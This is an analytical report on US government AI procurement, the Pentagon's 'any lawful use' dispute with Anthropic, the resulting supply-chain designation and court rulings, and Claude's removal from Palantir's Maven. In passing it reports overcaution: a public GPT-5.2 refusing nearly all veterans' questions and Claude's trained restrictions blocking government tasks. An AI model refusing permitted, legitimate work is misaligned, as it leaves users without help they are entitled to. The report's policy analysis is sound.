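| Permitted government use | Any lawful purpose | The purposes and scope of the contract or order | Apparently still limited |
| Political content | Vendor makes "commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles; diversity, equity and inclusion named as a dogma | Principles kept, but no dogma named | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; most mentions of the principles removed |
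| Foreign technology | Banned, including components | Vendor must maximise use of US-controlled models; incidental foreign parts allowed | Foreign-control duties need not be passed down to fully open models and open-source components |
| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's share of removal costs | Reasonable costs if it breaches the principles | Capped, and only after written notice and a failure to fix the breach | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

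The entry on permitted use is an inference. Will (2026) describes what changed after June in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and does not mention the broad licence coming back, which a reporter would probably have noticed. The law firm Wiley reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the final clause does override conflicting vendor policies and terms of service. But a developer's ban on a particular use conflicts with the clause only if the clause entitles the agency to that use. Without an "any lawful purpose" licence, most such bans probably still apply.

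The final clause also fills part of the gap in FedRAMP's rules on changes to a model. A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of a material change that increases bias, decreases "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", or makes answers worse or less truthful. If a developer retrained a chatbot to refuse far fewer requests, the contractor would now have to report it. An increase in refusals isn't on the list, although an agency could argue that it degrades performance. GSA thus treats the loss of a model's safeguards as something a buyer needs to know about, while the Pentagon wants developers' contractual limits removed.

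The government may test models itself for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but feared that officials could label content they disliked "ideological" and refuse to work with its vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to coerce a vendor, but would find it harder than under the earlier drafts. The executive order still requires agencies to buy only models that follow the two principles, so GSA could soften its clause but not remove the condition.

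Civilian agencies can still buy from a developer that sets firm limits on the use of its models. In late October, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic to give agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude usage with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

### Who should decide which lawful uses to allow?

Government purchases of personal data illustrate the argument over "any lawful use". Data brokers sell records of people's phone locations, purchases and web browsing, and US agencies have bought such records without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone location history from the phone company, but that case did not involve data for sale on the open market. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict these purchases, but the Senate did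 not pass it.

Suppose an intelligence office has bought the location records of a million Americans and wants a profile of each person showing where they work, where they worship and whom they meet. At an hour per profile, the job would take 500 analysts about a year, but a model could do it in days. The office's lawyers conclude that the work is lawful, but the developer's usage policy forbids mass surveillance of Americans.

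Supporters of an "any lawful use" term would say that this is not the developer's decision. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, and courts can stop an agency that breaks the law, but nobody elected the developer's executives. Congress considered a restriction and did not enact it. A developer that imposes the restriction anyway uses a contract to achieve what the bill's backers could not get passed. If each developer writes its own rules, what the government can do with purchased data will depend on which model an office has installed.

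The democratic argument assumes that voters and courts can find out what the office is doing. If the program is classified, they probably can't. The agency's own lawyers are the first to judge the work lawful, and it may be years before anyone outside tests that judgment. The developer isn't much of a check either, since it cannot see the prompts on a classified network. But because of its policy, someone in the agency at least has to notice that the work is contentious and decide whether to breach a contract. The argument is considerably stronger when Congress has openly authorised a use than when it has merely failed to forbid it.

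The government's practical worry is that a vendor's veto could make a mission fail. This worry seems weak in the case of the million profiles, where a delay of a week or two would rarely lead to deaths. It is stronger if a bomb has gone off and investigators want to search the same records for phones that were near the site. That search starts with data on a million people, nearly all innocent, so a cautious executive might decide that a ban on "mass surveillance" covers it. Officials would not want to debate the ban's wording with a company lawyer during the emergency. A developer could address much of this concern by defining its ban narrowly and agreeing to exceptions in advance, but it can't foresee every emergency.

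Opponents reply that the law lags behind what the technology can do. Until recently, compiling profiles from purchased data took the labour of 500 analysts. That expense did much to protect the people whose data was for sale, and it gave legislators less reason to prohibit the practice. A model removes that protection without any change in the law. This is the best argument for letting a developer keep its limit for now, and it applies almost perfectly to purchased data, but it supports a temporary limit better than a permanent one. If Congress considered AI-written profiles and deliberately allowed them, the developer could no longer say that the law had failed to keep up.

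A developer also knows how its model tends to fail. In the profiling job, the model might merge two people with the same name, or treat someone who delivers parcels to a mosque as a worshipper there. Amodei warned of a related fault, that Claude might over-collect. The department runs its own tests, but the developer has watched the model work for millions of other customers. This knowledge gives the developer good grounds to warn the buyer, or to refuse to support a use until the model improves. It doesn't justify a veto over a task that the model does well but the developer objects to on moral grounds.

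The remaining objection is that the Pentagon's order is too broad. Any customer may turn down a product because it dislikes the terms. The intelligence office could use another model for the profiling job and keep Claude for translating documents. But when the same term goes into every contract, a developer that won't allow the profiles loses the translation work too, even though its limit would never have affected translation. The department would answer that it can't know in advance what each system will be needed for, and that keeping two models costs money. That answer is reasonable for a command in the field but much less convincing for a payroll office.

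The purchased-data case therefore does not favour a blanket rule on either side. Supporters of the term are right that a company should not hold a permanent veto over uses that Congress has knowingly approved, and that a vague ban can do harm in an emergency. But neither point means that every AI contract needs the term. The department could keep it for systems where a refusal might endanger an operation, and negotiate limits for the rest.

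### Do the terms favour developers with fewer limits?

The order applies the same "any lawful use" wording to every vendor, but this gives an advantage to developers with fewer limits on use. For a developer that never restricted military use, the loss from dropping a constraint (k in the bargaining model above) is zero, so it can sign at once. A developer with limits has to give them up or forgo the contract, no matter how good its model is or how complete its security approvals are.

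Hosts and integrators may add to this advantage. Under the GSA clause, the main contractor is responsible for compliance even when another company made the model. If the developer's policy might conflict with an agency's order, the contractor has to resolve the conflict or risk a breach. It could avoid that risk by offering a model with looser terms. Palantir's comments show that such companies dislike being responsible for models they do not control.

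An open-weight model may have a further advantage, because an agency or integrator can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Its licence may still restrict some uses, and GSA's final clause keeps foreign-control duties on models that publish only their weights. The clause relaxes those duties for models that also publish their code and data.

The neutrality rules do not necessarily favour the same companies. Grok, whose owner had instructed it not to worry about giving offence, published antisemitic posts in July 2025 that would surely have failed a test for truth or neutrality. Yet xAI would probably have kept its contract under M-26-04, because the company said the faulty change had been live for about 16 hours, and an agency can terminate for default only if the vendor refuses to correct the problem.

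The "any lawful use" term is also a poor guide to which models will do military work, because it concerns only what developers write in their contracts. A developer could agree to it without changing a model that refuses nearly all of the veterans' questions, as the public version of GPT-5.2 did. Anthropic's models answered far more of them, but the company would have to give up its two prohibitions to sign.

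## Did being the only model on classified networks give Anthropic bargaining power?

In late 2025 Anthropic looked like a supplier the Pentagon could not easily do without. By most accounts Claude was the only language model actually in use on the military's classified networks, although Microsoft and Google had approval to run others there. Anthropic also had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million over two years. One of the company's executives said that, apart from the argument about usage limits, government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance, and the government did not dispute this. If an accredited position can protect a supplier's safety constraints at all, it should have done so in this case.

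Being the only model on classified networks got Anthropic about three months of serious negotiation, but no contract that kept its limits. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its staff to remove Claude. An appeals court has since upheld one of the two legal grounds for the designation.

### The talks

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". This was before Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum required such wording in every AI contract.

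Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, did not list them, so it is hard to tell how much the Pentagon gained. The company kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei wrote on January 15 that the proposed limits were based on the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another vendor.

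One of Anthropic's proposals seems to have backfired. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. They presumably meant to be flexible, but Michael later cited the offer as evidence that Anthropic wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any such role beyond its usage policy. Still, Michael's reaction is understandable, because commanders can plan around a flat ban but would have to involve a company executive in the middle of an operation if they needed to call for an exception.

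The quarrel was also becoming public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei and Michael complained about the "noise" in their emails.

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. The only detailed account of the meeting in the court's order comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said he had many other vendors to choose from who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

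He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry towards national defense, to compel the company to supply Claude without its restrictions.

These threats rest on opposite claims, as Judge Lin pointed out, because a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it. Compulsion would have let the Pentagon keep Claude without paying for a replacement. A compelled licence would have removed the contractual limits, but not any refusals that came from Claude's training. A designation would punish Anthropic but leave the Pentagon to find another model. The threat of compulsion is hard to explain unless officials thought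 Claude was worth keeping.

Hegseth did not carry out that threat, possibly because Anthropic, even under compulsion, would still have trained all later versions of Claude, and the government said it feared tampering in new versions.

On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the demand. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with it. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. The following morning Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

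### What leaving would cost

By the bargaining condition above, Anthropic's limits were safe only while they cost the Pentagon less than leaving would.

It was harder for the Pentagon to stop using Claude because analysts already relied on it through Palantir's platform and the department was conducting military operations. Trump and Hegseth both allowed up to six months for the phase-out, which suggests the department could not have dropped Claude overnight. Anthropic's lawyers used this in court, pointing out that the Pentagon was requiring the company to keep supplying Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

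Other facts made it easier for the Pentagon to drop Anthropic. Rival models already had approval to run at the secret level on Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Anthropic could not shut off a model the Pentagon had installed, so the department did not risk losing service in the middle of its work. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out.

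Amodei had already offered that help, which made Claude easier to replace. But Lin later cited the offer as one sign that Anthropic had negotiated respectfully in private, and argued from this that it had not tried to "strong-arm" the Pentagon in the talks.

The constraint seems to have done little to hinder the Pentagon's daily work. Similar limits had been in force for two years, and Michael cited nothing Anthropic had done to stop an operation. Officials worried that the limits might obstruct a future mission.

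Being the only model made that worry worse. When a network has only one model, its developer's ban in effect applies to everyone on the network, because a commander whose request falls under the ban has no other model to turn to. Anthropic's exclusive position therefore made Claude harder to replace, but it also made Claude's limits harder to accept. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the government, gives the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when the military depends on its AI and the vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

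That is a good reason to install a second model, but a much weaker reason to expel the first. The Pentagon could have kept Claude for the large amount of work that neither limit affected. It could also have let the contract end without calling the company a security risk. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made this point to the appeals court in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The designation therefore needs further explanation.

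### Deterring other vendors

The most likely explanation is that officials cared about what other developers would ask for. Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract. If he made an exception for the supplier he most needed, every other developer could cite it as a precedent. Keeping Claude would then mean giving up something on all his AI contracts, which might seem worse than losing it.

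The officials' statements fit this explanation. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Axios reported that Sharon Swingle, who defended the designation for the government in the appeals court, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". She was speaking about Anthropic, but the same logic applies to any vendor that sees a limit succeed.

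Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of the company. She noted that Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before officials had begun the formal process. She reasoned that a public example works by deterring others, presumably AI companies and defense contractors. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work in AI said the measures would discourage professional debate. These statements are evidence that the industry was frightened, but not that any developer changed its terms in response.

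The Pentagon gave a different account. Michael wrote in his memo justifying the designation that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, and again when it supposedly asked for an approval role. It rose further as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned the use of its technology in an operation. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly.

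Judge Lin did not believe this, because nobody in the record had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute was public. She also relied on a government filing that described a risk of tampering that would exist regardless of the rights the contract gave the Pentagon. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing. That inference may go too far, because Hegseth had told the company that signing would prevent it, and Michael was still trying to agree a contract on March 4. The government's lawyers more likely developed the tampering argument later, after dropping the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off.

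Whatever the motive, the threat gave Anthropic much more to lose. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be twenty times the contract's yearly value. Anthropic still refused, which suggests that it valued the two limits very highly, or that it expected Hegseth to back down or the courts to stop him.

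### Two designations

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Hegseth's March 3 determination relied on two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, is a defense statute that grew out of congressional concern in 2010 about attacks through globally sourced technology. Any agency head can use the second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. CCIA is a trade association of technology companies and joined a brief on Anthropic's side.

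| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the agency can protect | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology more widely |
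| Notice to the company | Not required by the statute | Required beforehand, or afterwards if the matter is urgent |
| Where the company can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Lin found nothing in the record to show which other measures the Pentagon had considered. Swingle told the appeals court that the department had needed to act quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a phase-out lasting up to six months.

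Neither designation revoked an accreditation. Claude kept its authorizations for FedRAMP High and IL5 work, and nobody had found a new fault in the cloud services that hosted it. But an accreditation only allows an agency to use a product. It doesn't protect the developer from a superior's order to stop, and an official who had granted an ATO for Claude could not rely on it to keep the model. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems and networks within 180 days, and also from the lists and marketplaces it uses to buy technology.

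Anthropic also could not stay on national security work by supplying Claude through Palantir's or AWS's accredited systems, because both laws let the Pentagon exclude a company as a subcontractor.

Civilian agencies treated Trump's order in much the same way, though no designation applied to them. On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorize a Claude model, saying its use was "strictly prohibited". The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude for Government, the version with FedRAMP High status, on March 3.

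Removing this permission took far less work than obtaining it. Anthropic's facility clearance alone took 18 months. The entire analysis behind the designation was Michael's four-page memo, dated the day before Hegseth acted. So a developer that spends heavily on accreditation cannot count on good security work to protect it in an unrelated dispute.

The designation turned out to be narrower than Hegseth's post. In the California case, the Justice Department said that section 3252 would not stop a defense contractor from using Claude for its other work. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could still forbid that under some other authority.

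### Two rulings

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Congress sends challenges under section 4713 straight to an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. It filed both on March 9. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26 and ruled for the company on nearly every claim on August 27. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

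| Issue | District court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Whether the company had fair notice | No, it had no chance to object beforehand | Yes, the Pentagon told it promptly and let it respond |
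| Whether Anthropic posed a risk as the law defines it | No | Yes |
| Result | Measures set aside | Exclusion stands |

The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different measures. Trump's order and Hegseth's post reached civilian agencies and private business unrelated to the military, so Lin had more reason to see them as punishment. The appeals court looked only at the Pentagon's supply chain. But the judges also drew opposite conclusions about free speech and fair notice from largely the same events.

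They disagreed most about what a developer's influence over its model consists of. Lin asked whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. Undisputed evidence showed that it could not, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She concluded that Anthropic differed from other developers only in that the Pentagon did not trust it.

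Katsas began with Claude's training, noting that Anthropic has blocked the model from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The company also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles. Katsas quoted its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, on the respect for privacy and political freedom that this instils, and Amodei on Claude's "identity, character, values, and personality". The majority treated these restrictions as part of the risk because they can stop Claude from doing what the government wants, and it used Anthropic's own descriptions of them as evidence.

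The D.C. Circuit added that such restrictions had stopped Claude from performing government users' tasks "on more than one occasion". One of these was probably the CDC's trouble with the public version of Claude. Lin had treated that as a minor problem that Anthropic promptly fixed. Katsas also wrote that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. According to Lin, Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object.

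This matters under section 4713 only if the law covers more than hostile acts, so much of the case depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had foreign spies and saboteurs in mind. The majority read "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control something skilfully, with no bad motive required. It held that the relevant question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as CCIA quotes the opinion.

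Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit deliberately subversive acts by deceptive means, which would exclude a company that states its limits openly in a contract. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that Henderson thought Anthropic fell within the definition of a supply-chain risk. That must be an error, probably a missing "not", because the passages CCIA quotes argue the opposite.

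Henderson objected mainly to the consequences of the majority's definition. She wrote that a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product.

Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, the introduction of unwanted functions, which suggests that it did not require malice for the rest. But "otherwise" usually introduces more of the same kind of thing, and the list begins with sabotage, which supports the opposite reading. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sides with the company, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the law supported a different reading.

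The majority's reading also affects other developers, because all the large ones train their models to refuse some requests. The public version of GPT-5.2 refused nearly all of the veterans' questions described earlier, so OpenAI's training would seem to count as manipulation under this definition. An agency head would still have to find that exclusion was necessary. But courts defer heavily to such findings on national security, so in practice the Pentagon would largely decide which developers' trained values are a risk.

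For now the two rulings leave Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to sell to other agencies. MeriTalk described the same split in April, after the courts' first, provisional decisions.

Even a complete court victory would not restore Anthropic's old position. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and her March injunction expressly did not require it to use Claude. A win in the appeals court would let the company compete for military work again, but the Pentagon could still insist on "any lawful use" terms and buy from someone else.

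On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree to rehear it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. These cases show that the court is willing to do this, but not how many similar requests it turned down. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction has been on hold, at both sides' request, while they waited for the D.C. Circuit to rule.

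### What Anthropic lost and gained

Anthropic's most direct loss was its contracts with the Pentagon, which the department cancelled, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. These presumably included the two-year agreement, which had run for less than eight months. Its $200 million value was a ceiling, so Anthropic may have lost much less revenue than that.

Other customers reacted quickly. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which was not involved in the dispute. Defense contractors began to review their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it.

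Anthropic forecast far larger losses. It expected the full measures to remove between 50 and 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and to reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. These figures come from an executive's declaration supporting the company's own lawsuit and are based on the assumption that every restriction would remain in force, but most did not. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the section 4713 exclusion, it called the danger a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

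The government argued that Anthropic had suffered no harm, citing news reports from April and June about its growing revenue. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company since March. The growth also doesn't show that the dispute helped Anthropic, since revenue might have risen faster without the dispute. The company kept its access to the civilian market, where GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic in October.

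Anthropic also regained some influence through a new product. On April 7 it announced a plan to use its Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together, and news outlets reported around then that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. Anthropic provided much of this help to national security customers for free, so it gained more goodwill than revenue.

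The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which was then excluding Anthropic under section 4713. It is unclear how officials reconciled that exclusion with wanting Mythos. They apparently wanted the model because it was good at the job. Lock-in can't have been the reason, because Mythos was new and no agency depended on it yet.

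## How hard was it to remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems?

The Pentagon stopped using Claude a little over seven months after President Trump's order of February 27, 2026. Hegseth had allowed six months, and some military users had predicted it would take 12 to 18. Installing another company's model was apparently the easiest step. The department also had to get the new models approved, rebuild work that depended on Claude and retrain its users, all during a war with Iran.

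### From the order to the last day of use

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth order the removal of Claude and allow six months, until August 27 |
| February 28 | The United States and Israel attack Iran |
| March 6 | A Pentagon memo gives staff and contractors 180 days, until September 2 |
| April 2 | A second memo restarts the 180 days, which moves the deadline to September 29 |
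| Early June | The Pentagon is still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| September 10 | Emil Michael says about 90 percent of the work has moved |
| October 5 | A Pentagon official says the department no longer uses Anthropic's products |

Hegseth did not intend to cut off the service overnight. In the same post that barred military contractors from dealing with Anthropic, he wrote that the company "will continue to provide" its services to the department, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* cites sources who said the military used Claude in its first strikes on Iran. Amodei also wanted to avoid a sudden break, and said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during combat, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic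 a supply chain risk* (2026).

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed the March memo. CBS News reported that it covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, and required contractors to stop using Anthropic's products on defense work. Only Davies could grant exemptions. A unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for managing the risk and show that "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

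The October statement comes from a BBC investigation, which Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) summarises in Spanish. Davies's second memo explains much of why the removal ran more than a month past Hegseth's deadline. Breaking Defense (2026) had already reported that this memo repeated the first almost word for word and restarted the countdown, though Genbeta says nobody has explained the delay. The second memo also left out the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Judge Lin had suspended one of the designations a week earlier but left the Pentagon free to drop Claude, so Davies probably reissued the order to avoid violating the injunction.

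The department therefore finished roughly on its revised schedule. The delay is only weak evidence that the work was harder than officials expected. The seven months also do not show how fast the Pentagon could have moved in an emergency, because offices tend to use the time they have.

### What Claude did in Maven

Claude was one component of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for military intelligence and targeting. The platform draws on large amounts of classified data to identify and rank possible targets, according to Capital Brief, which cites the Washington Post.

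Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military's Claude sat "on top" of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an agent acting on its own. For example, an analyst with several hundred reports about a missile site might have asked Claude for a one-page summary. Claude had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

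This arrangement meant that most of Maven could stay as it was, since its databases and data feeds did not come from Anthropic. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". Palantir benefits if people believe this, because it sells a platform on which customers can change models. Still, the claim is plausible if it covers only installation.

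People had built a good deal around Claude, though. Maven contained prompts written for it, according to Particle News, a digest of Reuters' reporting from March. These had to be retested on the new models. Parameter, which summarizes the same reporting, says Palantir had built Maven with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and would have to rebuild parts of it with a different AI.

Code that an AI tool has written is ordinary software, so it keeps running when the programmers lose the tool. The ban covered contractors, so Palantir's engineers had to find another tool for later work on Maven. But most of what they had to rebuild was probably the code that sent requests to Claude and handled its answers.

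Parameter reports that Pentagon developers were frustrated to lose Claude Code, and that staff went back to Microsoft Excel for some of the data queries Claude had been handling. An office could comply with the order this way without replacing Claude with another AI tool.

### Approvals

A replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months". On March 17 Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

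The longest forecasts came from users and contractors. Particle News reports an estimate of 12 to 18 months to recertify some systems. Capacity also reports up to 18 months, but mainly for retraining tools, rebuilding integrations and checking that dependent systems still worked. If Capacity is right, much of the work of switching would have been necessary even if the replacement model had already been fully accredited.

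The replacements arrived sooner than that. When the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight AI suppliers in May, Michael said it had already deployed models from xAI and OpenAI and was comparing them with what it had used before, according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that testing continued across classified systems into June. OpenAI's and Google's models had been available through approved hosts at the secret level since 2025, which presumably saved the department months.

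The 18-month estimate was clearly too high for the department as a whole. It may still be right for a few systems, because an official can declare that Claude has been removed from a system before anyone has certified a full replacement.

### Learning a new model's mistakes

Kahn's main worry was that Claude's regular users would keep checking for its mistakes after moving to a model that made different ones. Every model has its own typical errors, and these users had learned through trial and error which of Claude's answers needed a second look. Looking for the wrong errors would raise the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, at least at first.

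Analysts who had customised their work most closely to Claude would have the most habits to unlearn. Suppose an analyst had noticed that Claude sometimes confused villages with similar names, and so checked every place name but skimmed the rest of the summary. If the replacement model got the names right but tended to leave out the word "suspected", the same habit would lead the analyst to mistake a guess for a fact.

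An error like that does not shut down a system or hold up an operation, so officials could easily miss it. To find out how often it happened, the Pentagon would have to compare samples of analysts' work from before and after the change.

Many users did not want to switch. Military staff and contractors told Reuters in March that they thought Claude was better than the alternatives (Air Force Times, 2026). Some were delaying the switch, and others planned to go back to Claude once the two sides settled. A return became less likely on September 25, four days before the revised deadline, when the appeals court let the exclusion stand (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

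Hegseth's decision put much of the burden on the analysts and programmers. Their reluctance may have slowed the removal, but there is no sign that it made him reconsider.

### Conflicting accounts of the last months

On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved, and that everything in Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But according to Genbeta, former defense officials and contractors told the BBC that the military was using Claude for analysis, intelligence collection and operations against Iran until late September, and Claude was still in Maven more than a month after Hegseth's deadline.

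Michael was in a better position than anyone else quoted to know about the whole department. But he had also led the failed talks with Anthropic and written the memo justifying the designation, which was still before the appeals court. A quick and painless migration would make his decision look better. It is also unclear what he was counting. If 90 percent of systems had moved, the remaining 10 percent could still have included the heaviest users.

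His claim about Maven barely fits the other dates. "Months ago" in early September means July at the latest, and the Pentagon was still testing replacements on June 8. Palantir would have had to move all the Maven work within a few weeks of those tests, or finish it while tests continued elsewhere.

The contractors cited by the BBC had worked with the Pentagon on AI projects, so some may have seen Claude running. The former officials must have relied on colleagues for anything that happened after they left. Most of these sources were anonymous, and some may have resented the ban, as Reuters' sources did. But they described specific uses, including current military operations, so they were less likely to be only passing on an old impression.

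Both accounts could be roughly right if "transitioned" meant that new models were available in Maven and handled most requests. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has said that people who build AI applications for the department choose the model, so some teams might have kept Claude in their own applications until the deadline forced them to change. This explanation is a guess, and Michael's use of the word "all" counts against it.

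In *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, Stan (2026) reports that Sankar said on CBS on October 11 that Claude had "already been replaced," with no operational impact. Sankar would know which models Maven was using and whether the platform had failed during the change, but he was less likely to know whether an analyst in the field now spent twice as long on a report or had trusted a bad summary.

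He also had a commercial reason to call the change easy. In the same interview, he said that customers' ability to choose and switch models was driving Palantir's growth. But he had no obvious wish to disparage Anthropic. Palantir still works with the company, and Sankar said he did not regret doing so (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*).

Sankar is probably right that Maven had no gap in its AI tools during the war. He also said that 50 people once needed two weeks to plan 1,000 strikes for a single day, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is a fall from 4,000 hours of work to four. Even if he exaggerated tenfold, commanders would have noticed at once if Maven had lost those tools for a few days. The Pentagon had also arranged for Claude to keep running while its replacements were tested, which would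 help prevent a gap.

### What it cost, and whether the replacements are better

The cost of the removal is hard to estimate. Parameter mentions Maven-related contracts worth more than $1 billion, but that is the value of the platform, not the cost of changing the model inside it. An estimate would need to include Palantir's engineering time, the price of the new models and the hours staff spent testing prompts. Neither Michael's nor Sankar's reported remarks include any of these figures, or the number of people who had used Claude on classified networks. It is also unclear how many exemptions Davies granted, if any.

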